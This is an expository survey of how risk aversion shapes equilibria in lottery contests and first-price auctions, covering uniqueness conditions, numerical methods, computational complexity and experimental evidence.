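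For a risk-neutral contestant, the condition (1 − p)R/X = 1 gives a share of p = 1 − X/R, or zero if X exceeds R. With n identical contestants, the shares sum to 1 when X = (n − 1)R/n, which is the standard risk-neutral total. If contestants differ, their share functions differ too, but setting the sum of the shares equal to 1 still gives a single equation to solve for X.

Cornes and Hartley prove that a contest has only one equilibrium if every total allows each contestant only one share. That share then falls continuously as X rises, from nearly 1 at tiny totals to zero at a level they call the dropout value,

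[u(R) − u(0)]/u'(0).

The sum of the shares starts near n and falls to zero, so it equals 1 exactly once.

In the ten-player example, the dropout value is 0.55, but totals slightly above it allow several shares. At X = 0.563, a contestant could optimally supply nothing, 10% or about 25% of the total. Each share is a best reply to a different amount of rival spending, because X includes the contestant's own effort. Rivals spend 0.563 in the first case, 0.506 in the second and 0.421 in the third.

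Several shares are possible because contestants react so strongly to their rivals. In the symmetric equilibrium, each contestant spends 0.056 and their rivals spend a total of 0.506. If the rivals raised their total by 0.044, to 0.55, the contestant would cut their own spending by 0.056, to zero. A risk-neutral contestant never cuts spending by more than rivals have added.

### Why existence needs its own proof

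Standard existence theorems assume that payoffs change continuously with everyone's actions. In a lottery contest, payoffs jump when nobody makes any effort. If a contestant's rivals make no effort, any positive effort wins for certain, but half that effort would too, so the contestant has no best reply. Cornes and Hartley show that no rule for awarding the prize at zero effort removes the problem if there is at most one winner.

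The proof first requires every contestant to exert some small minimum effort. This makes payoffs continuous, so a standard theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. The proof then lets the minimum shrink towards zero. Total effort X cannot shrink to zero with it. If it did, some contestant would have a share p below 1, and the return to their effort, proportional to (1 − p)/X, would grow without limit. The limit of these equilibria is therefore an equilibrium of the original contest.

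This works for any smooth, increasing, concave utility functions. Skaperdas and Gan earlier found conditions under which an equilibrium exists for two contestants with constant absolute risk aversion, under a broader class of rules for choosing the winner. *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests* (Jensen, 2015) deals with the same jump for risk-neutral contestants and also covers patent races that may end without a winner.

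### Conditions that restore uniqueness

Under CARA, the share has an explicit formula. With δ = 1 − e^(−αR), it is

p = (1 − αX/δ)/(1 − αX)

up to the dropout value δ/α, and zero beyond it. Each total allows one share, so the equilibrium is unique, even if contestants differ in α.

For other utility functions, Cornes and Hartley give a simple test. The equilibrium is unique if a loser's marginal utility is never more than twice a winner's:

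u'(−x) ≤ 2u'(R − x) for every effort x between 0 and R.

In the counterexample, a contestant who has spent nothing has marginal utility of 1 after losing and 0.1 after winning, a ratio of ten.

Any smooth utility function over total wealth passes the test when the prize is small enough, because people are nearly risk neutral over small gambles. Under CRRA, the prize must be at most a fraction 1 − 2^(−1/r) of initial wealth, which is three-quarters for square-root utility and half for logarithmic utility. Prudent contestants also pass if their absolute risk aversion never exceeds 1/(2R). Contestants with non-increasing absolute risk aversion are prudent, so they pass under the same limit.

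The test is stricter than necessary. For the family u(c) = c − kc² with R = 1, it guarantees uniqueness up to k = 0.25, but solving the share condition directly shows that each total allows only one share up to about k = 0.37. Groups of three can exclude everyone else only if k is at least 0.448, just below the 0.45 in the counterexample. At k = 0.44, a fourth contestant would join any group of three, though groups of four or more could still exclude others.

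Quadratic utility also has the unusual feature that people become more averse to a given gamble as they get richer. In the counterexample, absolute risk aversion rises from 0.9 at a payoff of zero to 9 at a payoff of 1. Cornes and Hartley conjectured that the equilibrium is always unique if absolute risk aversion does not increase with wealth. Their simulations with CRRA utility fitted the conjecture, but they had no proof.

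Yamazaki's *The uniqueness of pure-strategy Nash equilibrium* (2009) gives a proof of uniqueness based on share functions, but Jindapon and Whaley found an error in it in *Risk lovers and the rent over-investment puzzle* (2015). The proof assumes that the utility difference between winning and losing does not rise with effort. Under risk aversion it does rise, and in the counterexample it equals 0.55 + 0.9x. Yamazaki's *On the Existence and uniqueness of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibrium in Rent-Seeking Games* (2010) also concludes that the equilibrium is unique, but uses cumulative best replies, an argument that Jindapon and Whaley do not discuss.

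The conclusion is correct, and a direct calculation confirms it. Let a be a loser's marginal utility, b a winner's, D the utility difference between winning and losing, and s = 1 − p. Expected marginal utility is M = pb + sa, and the condition for an active contestant's share is

sD/X − M = 0.

Hold X fixed and raise p. At any solution, the left side changes at the rate

[s²a − (1 + s²)b]/s + X·[p·u''(R − x) + s·u''(−x)].

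Only the term s²a can push this rate above zero. Let A be a loser's absolute risk aversion. If absolute risk aversion does not increase with wealth, −u'' is at most A·u' everywhere between the losing and winning payoffs. Integrating over that range gives a − b ≤ A·D. Substituting this, and using the condition itself to replace X with sD/M, shows that the rate is at most

−b·[s(1 − s + s²)a + (1 + s²)(1 − s)b]/(sM),

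which is negative. The left side can therefore cross zero only from above, so it does so at most once, and each total allows one share. No limit on the size of risk aversion or of the prize is necessary, except that wealth must cover whatever a contestant might spend.

The timing of payment also matters. If contestants pay for effort one period before the outcome, as in Menegatti's model, the cost of extra effort no longer depends on the chance of winning. For a given total effort, a larger share for a contestant then lowers the benefit of extra effort and raises its cost, so the two can be equal at only one share, however risk aversion varies with wealth.

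### Contestants who differ in risk aversion

The CARA share formula gives a contestant with a lower α a larger share of any given total, so the less risk averse of two otherwise identical contestants always spends more. If R = 1 and the two contestants have α = 1 and α = 2, the first spends 0.245 and wins 61% of the time, while the second spends 0.154. The first would spend only 0.231 against an opponent with α = 1, so a more risk-averse opponent makes them spend more here. By contrast, in the all-pay auction for a prize of known value, the more risk-averse of two bidders bids more on average.

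Which contestant is more likely to win depends on the rules of the contest. Skaperdas and Gan find that when losers bear their full costs, the more risk-averse contestant may have either the better or the worse chance of winning.

With more contestants, the risk-averse may drop out altogether. For a prize of 1, a contestant with α = 2 stays out once total effort reaches 0.432. Two contestants with α = 1 exert a total effort of 0.462, which is enough to exclude any number of contestants with α = 2. Three risk-neutral contestants exert a total effort of 0.667, which excludes everyone with α = 1, because they stay out once total effort reaches 0.632.

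Jindapon and Yang (2020), in *Free riders and the optimal prize in public‐good funding lotteries*, find a similar pattern when a charity or government pays for a public good by selling lottery tickets. The equilibrium is unique when players have CARA or CRRA utility, and more risk-averse players buy fewer tickets and are more likely to buy none. The lottery may raise nothing if too few participants are reasonably tolerant of risk, a failure that risk-neutral models do not predict.

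### Large contests

As the number of identical contestants grows, each one's share approaches zero, so total effort approaches the dropout value. The share of the prize that they spend therefore approaches

[u(R) − u(0)]/[R·u'(0)].

This is the average slope of the utility function between 0 and R, divided by its slope at 0. It equals 1 under risk neutrality and is lower the more risk averse contestants are. In the quadratic example it is 0.55. Cornes and Hartley prove that the limit holds in every equilibrium, even when a contest has several.

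Under CARA, the limit is

(1 − e^(−αR))/(αR).

As the number of contestants grows, their total spending approaches about 0.95 of the prize at αR = 0.1, 0.632 at αR = 1 and 0.20 at αR = 5. Ten contestants with αR = 1 together spend 0.607 of the prize.

Whether more competition raises total effort also depends on whether each contestant has only one possible share of any given total effort. If so, a newcomer who takes part raises the total and lowers every active incumbent's chance of winning and payoff. In the quadratic example, by contrast, total effort in the symmetric equilibrium peaks at 0.566 with six contestants and falls to 0.563 with ten.

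When contestants differ in α, the least risk-averse determine the limit, because once there are enough of them, they drive out everyone else. Cornes and Hartley show that if each contestant's α is drawn independently from the same distribution, the limit is almost surely the CARA formula evaluated at the lowest α in that distribution's range. If the range extends down to zero, total spending approaches the value of the prize, even though all contestants are risk averse. Low spending in a small contest therefore may not last when entry is open to a varied population.

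The result holds only if the number of contestants with α near the minimum keeps growing. If exactly two contestants are risk neutral and all the others have αR above about 1.6, the two spend half the prize between them and the others stay out. Adding more of these risk-averse contestants doesn't change total effort.

Skill can also keep a risk-averse contestant active, because the dropout value is proportional to how much a first unit of effort adds to the chance of winning. With αR = 1, a contestant facing a crowd of risk-neutral rivals must be at least 1/0.632, or about 1.6, times as productive as each of them to stay active.

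No contestant is excluded if the first unit of effort is infinitely productive, as in a common version of Tullock's contest where winning chances are proportional to x^m, with m between 0 and 1. With identical CARA contestants, the limit is m times the earlier formula, or about 0.32 for m = 1/2 and αR = 1. With equal numbers of two types, the more risk averse keep total effort below what the less risk averse would spend on their own. Economists often use this version for convenience, but it hides the selection effect.

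### Loss aversion and risk-loving contestants

Sufficiently strong loss aversion can also produce multiple equilibria, as rising absolute risk aversion can. Cornes and Hartley (2012) show this in *Loss Aversion in Contests*. In the simple case where losses weigh λ times as much as gains, the share condition allows more than one share only when λ exceeds 2. For λ = 3 and R = 1, two contestants who spend 1/6 each can keep out any number of identical rivals, because an outsider's first unit of effort raises their chance of winning at a rate of 3, which equals the weight they put on losing that unit.

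A contest can have a unique equilibrium even when the contestants like risk. Jindapon and Whaley study contestants with convex utility, for whom the Arrow-Pratt measure is negative. They prove that a unique equilibrium exists if the absolute value of this measure varies by at most a factor of two over the relevant range of wealth. Convex exponential utility always meets this condition because its measure is constant, and the CARA formulas still hold with a negative α.

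Large groups of risk lovers spend more in total than the prize is worth. With R = 1 and α = −1.5, two contestants spend only 0.424 in total, less than the risk-neutral 0.5, because they are prudent as well as risk loving. The total first exceeds 1 with five contestants, reaches 1.224 with six, and approaches about 2.32 as the number of contestants grows.

A risk-neutral contestant drops out once total effort reaches R, and a risk-averse one drops out at a lower total. *Risk attitudes and heterogeneity in simultaneous and sequential contests* (Jindapon and Yang, 2017) accordingly shows that when effort is equally productive for everyone, enough risk lovers drive out all the risk-neutral and risk-averse contestants.

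## Bidders who differ in risk aversion, and solving for equilibrium numerically

In a lottery contest, rivals affect a contestant only through their total effort, so finding the equilibrium still means solving one equation in one unknown, even when contestants differ in risk aversion. In a first-price auction, however, a bidder's best bid depends on how each rival's bid varies with that rival's value, so we have to solve for all the bidding functions together.

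### The equations for two bidders

Suppose bidder 1 has utility u₁ and a value drawn from distribution F₁, while bidder 2 has utility u₂ and a value drawn from F₂. Values are independent and lie between 0 and 1, and each bidder knows the other's utility function and distribution. The equations are simplest in terms of inverse bid functions, where φ₁(b) is the value at which bidder 1 bids b and φ₂(b) is the value at which bidder 2 does.

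If bidder 1 bids b, they win when bidder 2's value is below φ₂(b), so their expected utility is F₂(φ₂(b))·u₁(v − b). Setting its slope in b to zero and substituting v = φ₁(b) gives

φ₂'(b) = [F₂(φ₂)/F₂'(φ₂)] · [u₁'(φ₁ − b)/u₁(φ₁ − b)].

Bidder 2's condition is the same with the subscripts exchanged:

φ₁'(b) = [F₁(φ₁)/F₁'(φ₁)] · [u₂'(φ₂ − b)/u₂(φ₂ − b)].

Bidder 1's utility function determines the slope of bidder 2's inverse bid function, and vice versa. In equilibrium, each bidder's bids must make the other's bids optimal.

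A bidder with value zero bids zero, so φ₁(0) = φ₂(0) = 0. The two bidders have the same highest bid, b̄, because neither would bid more than it takes to win for certain. So φ₁(b̄) = φ₂(b̄) = 1, but b̄ is unknown.

The equilibrium conditions are ordinary differential equations, as *The averaging principle* (2012) correctly calls them, because the bid is the only variable. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) describes the risk-neutral version as a system of partial differential equations, which would involve rates of change in two or more variables, and Bichler and colleagues use the same term in their 2025 study of bidders with different utility functions. Computers routinely solve ordinary differential equations, but this system is awkward because of its behaviour at the two ends of the bid range.

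### A singular start and an unknown end

With uniform values and CRRA utility, the system becomes

φ₂' = (1 − r₁)φ₂/(φ₁ − b),

φ₁' = (1 − r₂)φ₁/(φ₂ − b).

At the lowest bid, b = 0, both right-hand sides take the form 0/0. *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014) points out that the standard existence and uniqueness theorem therefore does not apply there.

Suppose bidder 1 is risk neutral and bidder 2 has square-root utility, so r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1/2. Near zero, the equilibrium is close to φ₁ = 2b and φ₂ = 1.5b, so bidders with low values bid almost as if their rival had the same attitude to risk as they do. These two lines satisfy both equations, but they would give bidder 1 a top bid of 1/2 and bidder 2 a top bid of 2/3. Infinitely many curved solutions leave the origin with the same slopes, so solving upward from zero doesn't identify the equilibrium, which is the only solution where both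 bidders reach a value of 1 at the same bid.

The alternative is to guess b̄ and work downwards, adjusting the guess until both functions reach zero together. But small errors grow on the way, and near zero in this example, an error in the ratio of value to bid grows about 5.5-fold each time the bid halves. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) gives this instability as the main reason economists consider the system hard to solve. Marshall, Meurer and colleagues (1994), in *Numerical Analysis of Asymmetric First Price Auctions*, developed early algorithms for solving it. Their bidders are risk neutral but have different value distributions, as happens when some bidders collude.

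Other methods do not start at one end and step toward the other. *The Option Value of Contract Duration* (2024), a study of US timber auctions, approximates the inverse bid functions and finds the top bid at the same time. *Procurements with Bidder Asymmetry in Cost and Risk-Aversion* takes a method for risk-neutral bidders from a 2011 paper by Fibich and Gavish and applies it to contractors with CRRA utility.

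Differences in risk aversion therefore lead to the same numerical problem as differences in value distributions, and the same methods work.

### An exact solution for power utility

Some cases of the risk-neutral system have closed forms. *Auction Theory Adaptations for Real Life Applications* (2018) mentions uniform distributions with different ranges. The example with a risk-neutral and a square-root bidder is also more tractable than it looks, because the ratio

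[(φ₁ − b)/φ₁²] / [√(φ₂ − b)/φ₂^(3/2)]

stays constant as b rises. To verify this, differentiate its logarithm and substitute the two equations. Near b = 0, where φ₁ ≈ 2b and φ₂ ≈ 1.5b, the ratio is 3√3/8. At the top, where both functions equal 1, it is √(1 − b̄). Hence 1 − b̄ = 27/64, and the top bid is 37/64, or about 0.578.

For a risk-neutral bidder and a CRRA bidder with any r between 0 and 1, the same argument gives

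(1 − b̄)^r = (2 − r)^(2−r) / [4(1 − r)^(1−r)].

The constant ratio also links φ₂ to φ₁ at every bid, so only one differential equation remains. We still have to solve it numerically, but we no longer have to guess the top bid.

At a value of 0.8, the square-root bidder bids 0.487, less than the 0.533 they would bid against another square-root bidder. The risk-neutral bidder bids 0.431 instead of 0.400. The two bids move towards each other, but the more risk-averse bidder still bids more at every value between 0 and 1. The item therefore sometimes goes to the bidder with the lower value.

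### When risk aversion is private

Bidders rarely know exactly how risk averse their rivals are. Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, restate a model from their earlier work in which each bidder privately knows both their value and their own r. Values are uniform on [0,1], and each r is an independent draw from the same distribution. If the least risk-averse bidders are risk neutral, a bidder with risk aversion r bids

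b(v) = (n − 1)v/(n − r)

as long as this is no more than (n − 1)/n, the highest bid a risk-neutral bidder would make.

This is the same formula as when all bidders have the same r, and it does not depend on the distribution of rivals' risk aversion. Each rival bids a fixed fraction of a uniformly distributed value, so the chance that a rival bids below b is proportional to b. Rivals' risk aversion changes the constant of proportionality, but multiplying the chance of winning by a constant does not change the best bid.

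The formula fails for bids above (n − 1)/n of the highest possible value because risk-neutral rivals never bid that much. Above that threshold, raising a bid improves the chance of winning only against risk-averse rivals. The chance of winning therefore rises more slowly, and bidders bid less than the linear formula predicts. With four bidders and values up to $10, the threshold is $7.50, which a bidder with r = 1/4 reaches at a value of about $9.38. If r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula covers 87.5% of values. Laboratory tests have to treat the remaining bids separately.

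Cox and colleagues note that the upper part has no simple closed form. It is still the solution of an ordinary differential equation, even though bidders now differ in two ways. Let H(b) be the chance that one rival bids below b. A bidder with risk aversion r who chooses b must have the value

v = b + (1 − r)·H(b)/[(n − 1)H'(b)].

For each r, the chance that a bidder's value is below this level equals the chance that they bid less than b. Averaging these chances over r must give H(b) again, so the only unknown is the function H.

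With two bidders, each equally likely to be risk neutral or to have square-root utility, one can solve this equation exactly. Below b = 1/2, H(b) is 7b/4. Square-root bidders bid 2v/3 up to v = 3/4, and above that they bid

b(v) = (2v − 1)/3 + 49/[48(1 + v)²].

One can check directly that no bidder gains by bidding differently. The example also shows that an equilibrium can exist when all bidders have CRRA utility and zero wealth, a case that the general existence proof by Gentry and colleagues does not cover.

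*Numerical Computation of Equilibrium Bid Functions in a First-Price Auction* (Van Boening, Rassenti and Smith, 1998) computes equilibrium bid functions for richer distributions of risk aversion. It studies four bidders whose exponents, 1 − r, come from a beta distribution, and it allows some of them to like risk.

The table compares two-bidder auctions with uniform values. In the third and fourth rows, each bidder knows the other's utility function. In the fifth and sixth, each knows only that the other is equally likely to be either type.

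| Bidder and rival | Bid at value 0.5 | Bid at value 0.8 | Bid at value 1 | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both risk neutral | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Both square-root | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| Risk neutral, rival known to be square-root | 0.256 | 0.431 | 0.578 | 0.386 |
| Square-root, rival known to be risk neutral | 0.323 | 0.487 | 0.578 | 0.386 |
| Risk neutral, rival's type unknown | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.382 |
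| Square-root, rival's type unknown | 0.333 | 0.515 | 0.589 | 0.382 |

### Comparing revenue without solving for bids

When risk aversion is private information, the bidder with the highest value may lose a first-price auction. In the example with two types, a bidder with square-root utility and value 0.6 bids 0.40 and beats a risk-neutral bidder with value 0.75, who bids 0.375. The bidder with value 0.75 would win a second-price auction. Maskin and Riley's revenue comparison does not cover this case because it relies on both auctions having the same winner.

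Che and Gale (2006), in *Revenue comparisons for auctions when bidders have arbitrary types*, compare revenue anyway by imagining a risk-neutral "benchmark" bidder who faces n − 1 real bidders. For each equilibrium bid by a real bidder, they find the value at which the benchmark bidder would choose the same bid. This turns the distribution of real bids into a distribution of benchmark values.

Benchmark bidders are risk neutral, so the envelope argument applies to them. Che and Gale prove that the seller's expected revenue in a first-price auction is at least the expected value of the second-highest of n draws from that auction's benchmark distribution. In a second-price auction, expected revenue exactly equals the corresponding value for its own benchmark distribution. The revenue comparison therefore depends on which auction has the higher benchmark values.

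In a second-price auction, a benchmark bidder bids their value and a real bidder bids w, the most they would pay, so the benchmark value for the real bidder's bid is w. In a first-price auction, suppose a real bidder and a benchmark bidder with value v both bid b. They face the same rivals, and so the same trade-off between price and the chance of winning. The benchmark bidder's gain, v − b, and the real bidder's u/u' must therefore equal the same number, which depends only on b. For a risk-averse bidder, u/u' is at least as large as the gain, w − b, so v − b is at least w − b, and v is at least w. Benchmark values are therefore higher in the first-price auction, and so is revenue.

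For example, the square-root bidder with value 0.6 bids 0.40, as a risk-neutral bidder with value 0.8 would, so their benchmark value in the first-price auction is 0.8, compared with 0.6 in the second-price auction. The lower of the two bidders' benchmark values averages 0.382 in the first-price auction, which matches the revenue in the table, and 0.333 in the second-price auction.

This version of the argument assumes smooth utility, but Che and Gale's own proof compares pairs of bids, so it also covers utility functions with kinks. Bidders may differ in their values, risk aversion, cash and borrowing costs in any combination, and some combinations may occur with positive probability. Che and Gale also extend the ranking to many preferences that violate expected utility. But the method requires each bidder's characteristics to be independent draws from the same distribution, and assumes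 a symmetric equilibrium exists.

Bidders' own preferences between the formats are less robust. A risk-neutral bidder who may face risk-averse rivals does better in the second-price auction. Che and Gale also note that bidders with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) are no longer indifferent between the two formats if α differs across bidders.

### Approximations for weak risk aversion

The perturbation method that Fibich and colleagues used for all-pay auctions also works in a symmetric first-price auction. Let u(y) = y − εy² again, with a small ε. Dropping terms in ε² and higher powers,

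u(y)/u'(y) ≈ y + εy².

Write the bid as b₀(v) + εb₁(v), where b₀ is the risk-neutral bid. Substituting this into the first-price equation and collecting the terms in ε gives

(G·b₁)' = G'·(v − b₀)².

The right-hand side contains only known functions, so one integration gives b₁ for any distribution of values. With two bidders and uniform values, G = v and b₀ = v/2, so (v·b₁)' = v²/4 and

b(v) ≈ v/2 + εv²/12.

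For CARA utility, ε = α/2, so the approximation becomes v/2 + αv²/24. We can test it against the exact formula for a bidder with value 1.

| α | Exact CARA bid | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 2 | 0.581 | 0.583 |
| 5 | 0.677 | 0.708 |

The approximation works well even at α = 2 because the exact formula, expanded in powers of α, has no α² term, and the next term is −α³v⁴/2880. The corresponding all-pay approximation is much less reliable under strong risk aversion.

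Expected revenue rises by about ε/24. With ε = 1/2, the approximation gives expected revenue of 0.354, close to the values that Fibich and Gavious computed for quadratic, logarithmic and CARA utility. The approximation is the same for all three functions because it depends only on absolute risk aversion at zero.

### Auctions with many bidders

Fibich and Gavious also derive an approximation that does not require weak risk aversion, only a large number of bidders. Let A be absolute risk aversion at a gain of zero. With uniform values, the first-price bid is approximately

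v − v/(n − 1) + (v + Av²/2)/(n − 1)².

Risk aversion appears only in the last term. As n grows, the winner's gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and a smooth utility function is nearly a straight line over small gains. Risk aversion therefore changes bids and revenue only by an amount of order 1/n². Fibich and Gavious prove the same for auctions in which the winner pays the kth-highest bid, where k is at least 3 and stays fixed as n grows.

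For uniform values, their formula implies a revenue increase of A/(2n²). With six bidders and A = 1, this is 0.014, twice the increase of about 0.007 that they computed for CARA bidders. The weak-risk-aversion method gives a better estimate:

α(n − 1)/[2n(n + 1)(n + 2)].

At α = 1 and n = 6, this is also about 0.007. The large-auction formula shows how quickly the effect fades, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect accurately with only six bidders.

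The result assumes that absolute risk aversion is finite at zero, which is not true of CRRA utility without wealth. Under square-root utility, revenue is n/(n − 1/2) times the risk-neutral level, so the increase is of order 1/n. With 20 bidders, it is 2.6%, compared with about 0.1% for CARA at α = 1.

In an all-pay auction, risk aversion matters no matter how many bidders there are, because a high bidder can still lose a large sum. Fibich and Gavious prove that risk aversion always lowers the limit that revenue approaches as the number of bidders grows. With uniform values and u(y) = y − y²/2, this limit is about 0.74, compared with 1 under risk neutrality. They find a similar loss of revenue when losers pay only a fixed fraction of their bids, and when the winner pays the lowest bid. Risk aversion has no effect on the limit if the winner's payment approaches the winner's value, whatever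 that value is, as the number of bidders grows.

### Learning an equilibrium on a grid

The grid-based learning method that Bichler and colleagues introduced in 2022 avoids differential equations altogether. It is called SODA, short for Simultaneous Online Dual Averaging, and has three stages:

1. Replace the continuous ranges of values and bids by a grid. A bidder's strategy becomes a table that gives the probability of each bid at each value, so the bidder may randomise.
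2. Start from some initial tables and calculate how much each bid would earn at each value against the rivals' current tables. Add this to a running total for that bid, and shift probability towards the bids with the highest totals. Repeat until the tables settle.
3. Calculate the most that any bidder could gain by switching to their best strategy. If this gain is tiny, the tables are an approximate equilibrium.

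A different utility function changes only the payoffs in the second stage. With rivals' tables held fixed, expected utility is linear in a bidder's own probabilities, even if utility is concave in money, so each update stays simple.

Bichler and colleagues prove that if the process settles on one bid for each value, the result is an equilibrium of the grid auction. For auctions of a single item, they also show that the result approximates an equilibrium of the continuous auction, if one exists. The process is not always guaranteed to settle. Similar algorithms cycle or behave chaotically in many games, and the usual conditions that rule this out do not hold everywhere in the grid auction. The final check also does not show that the equilibrium is unique.

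Bichler and colleagues cite results that support convergence in symmetric all-pay and first-price auctions, where bidders are alike. These results do not extend to bidders with different utility functions, so in that case the only assurance comes from the check afterwards.

### Does risk aversion cost a bidder profit?

Bichler and colleagues (2025) used SODA to find the equilibrium between a risk-neutral bidder and a CRRA bidder with r = 0.2, with values uniform between 0 and 100. In the first-price auction, the risk-averse bidder earns 16.0 on average and the risk-neutral bidder 15.4. The constant-ratio solution gives the same averages, with a top bid of about 52.7. If both bidders were risk neutral, each would earn 16.7.

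The risk-averse bidder loses some profit by bidding high but faces a less aggressive rival. The risk-neutral bidder loses even more profit because it has to compete with the higher bids.

Bichler and colleagues also consider bidders who wrongly assume that their rival shares their own attitude to risk. The risk-neutral bidder then bids v/2 and the risk-averse bidder bids v/1.8. A direct calculation gives profits of 15.0 for the risk-neutral bidder and 16.2 for the risk-averse one. Learning the rival's true attitude to risk barely helps the risk-neutral bidder if the rival's bidding rule stays fixed. Bichler and colleagues prove that the risk-neutral bidder's best reply to any rival who bids a constant fraction of their value is still v/2, capped at the rival's highest possible bid.

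Their paper goes too far in stating that equilibria with asymmetric utility functions "were unknown so far". In 1998, Van Boening and colleagues had computed equilibria for bidders with different risk attitudes, although in their model each bidder's attitude is private and comes from a common distribution. *Procurements with Bidder Asymmetry in Cost and Risk-Aversion* is a closer precedent, since its contractors can have different, commonly known CRRA parameters. For all-pay auctions, Klose and Schweinzer had found explicit rules for one risk-neutral and one variance-averse bidder. The 2025 study adds the comparison of profits and a game in which firms choose their risk attitudes.

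### Choosing a bidding agent's attitude to risk

In that game, two firms compete repeatedly through automated bidding agents, as advertisers do when they buy space on websites. To maximise its average profit, each firm first chooses the exponent 1 − r in its agent's utility function. The agents then play the equilibrium for the chosen pair of exponents. An exponent below 1 makes the agent risk averse, and an exponent above 1 makes it risk seeking.

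In the first-price auction, both firms choose the most risk-seeking agent available. With exponents of 1.25, each firm earns 18.5, compared with 16.7 when both agents are risk-neutral. A risk-seeking agent bids less, and the rival's agent responds by bidding less too. The firm benefits from this response only if the rival's agent knows or learns about the firm's choice. Against a rival who always bids v/2, no agent earns more than a risk-neutral one.

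The published payoffs are not precise enough to confirm this for small changes. When one firm's exponent rises from 1 to 1.05 and its rival's stays at 1, the firm's computed profit falls from 16.749 to 16.747. The constant-ratio solution gives an increase from 16.67 to about 16.79, so the conclusion holds, and the computed fall is due to the grid's approximation error.

For the all-pay auction, Bichler and colleagues report that each firm's dominant strategy is to choose the most risk-averse agent and that this raises profits, but neither claim matches their own figures. Against a risk-neutral agent, the most risk-averse choice, r = 0.25, earns 16.49, slightly less than the 16.51 from risk neutrality. When both firms choose r = 0.25, each earns only 14.2, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. With the same payoffs, it is also an equilibrium for both to choose r = 0.15 or for both to choose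 r = 0.20. The differences that separate these equilibria are mostly below 0.1, while the computed profit for two risk-neutral agents is 0.16 below its exact value. Power utility also has no standard meaning for losses, so the results depend on how the program handles them.

### How hard equilibria are to compute

Computer scientists have asked whether any algorithm can find first-price equilibria efficiently, meaning in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Many of their negative results use PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, such as finding an equilibrium of a finite game. A PPAD-complete problem is among the hardest in the class. An efficient algorithm for it would make every other problem in the class efficiently solvable, and nobody has found such an algorithm.

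*On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (2021) proves that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with only five possible bids, when bidders may hold inconsistent beliefs, for example when two bidders disagree about the distribution of a third bidder's value. *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules* (2023) proves that the problem is also hard with consistent beliefs, but its proof uses an unusual tie-breaking rule.

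Equilibria can also be hard to compute when bidders' values depend on one another. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2025) studies auctions with a finite list of possible values and bids, and proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether an equilibrium without randomisation exists. An equilibrium always exists if bidders can randomise, but *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) proves that finding one approximately is PPAD-complete, even with three possible bids.

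Equilibrium is easier to compute in the standard symmetric auction. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms for bidders whose values are independent draws from one continuous distribution. When bids must come from a fixed list, the usual integral formula does not apply, and an equilibrium is a set of values at which bidders switch from one bid to the next. The algorithm starts with a guess of the expected payoff of a bidder with the highest possible value and computes the switching points from highest to lowest. It then adjusts the guess until the lowest point is almost exactly zero. Each extra digit of accuracy adds only a modest amount of computation.

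When any bid is possible, an exact formula exists, but evaluating it still takes computation. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that if an algorithm can learn about the distribution only by querying its value at individual points, halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of queries needed. If the distribution is piecewise polynomial and the pieces are given in advance, their algorithm finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time.

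The auction with independent values drawn from different distributions lies between these cases. Its computational complexity was still unknown in October 2026, so the numerical difficulty of the two-bidder system is not evidence that the problem is hard in this formal sense.

All of these results assume risk-neutral bidders. Risk neutrality is a special case of concave utility, so the hard cases remain hard for any method meant to handle every concave utility function. But the hardness proofs rely on inconsistent beliefs, correlated values or unusual tie-breaking, and none of them uses risk aversion.

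## Evidence from laboratory experiments and auction data

In a laboratory auction, the experimenter assigns each bidder a value v, announces the distribution F and pays the winner v minus the bid in cash. The experimenter can therefore calculate what a risk-neutral bidder would bid. Field data don't include bidders' values, so an economist has to infer both the values and any risk aversion from the bids.

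### First-price bids above the risk-neutral prediction

With n bidders and values distributed uniformly from zero upwards, a risk-neutral bidder with value v bids (n−1)v/n in a first-price auction. From the early 1980s, James Cox, Vernon Smith and James Walker ran a long series of these auctions in which people bid more than this. Cox and colleagues recount in their 1992 paper that the early tests used only winning bids. These bids were significantly above the risk-neutral prediction, and the share of their value that winners bid also varied significantly from one winner to another. Identical risk-averse bidders would not differ in this way, so Cox and colleagues developed the model in which each bidder has a private r.

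*Theory and Individual Behavior of First-Price Auctions* (Cox, Smith and Walker, 1988) reports that 47 experiments generally support this model but do not support the version in which bidders differ only in their values. However, CRRA predicts that a line relating a person's bids to their values passes through zero, and too many of the estimated lines did not. Some people with low values bid almost nothing, and a few bid their full value or more. Cox and colleagues call these "throwaway bids", because someone with a low value is unlikely to win and may not take the auction seriously.

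CRRA also predicts that multiplying all cash payoffs by a constant leaves bids unchanged. When Cox and colleagues tripled payoffs, bids did not change significantly. Smith and Walker later multiplied payoffs by as much as 20, and bids rose slightly further above the risk-neutral level, but the increase was not significant.

The model predicted bids less accurately when the experimenters changed the shape of the payoff. If a winner's payment is proportional to the square of their profit, a CRRA bidder's exponent doubles. With four bidders, someone with r = 1/2 should then bid like a risk-neutral person, cutting their bid from 0.857v to 0.75v. Cox, Smith and Walker (1985), in *Experimental Development of Sealed-bid Auction Theory*, found that with a quadratic payment people bid less only when their potential profit was below 50 cents, the break-even level. Above that, they tended to bid relatively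 more. Cox and colleagues suggest that people were trying to earn at least as much as in the ordinary auctions, which an expected-utility maximiser would not do.

### How much do high bids cost?

Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, argued that these tests should have measured deviations by the expected profit bidders gave up, because a bid can be far from the prediction and still cost the bidder almost nothing. Harrison concluded that the evidence was too weak to reject the simple models.

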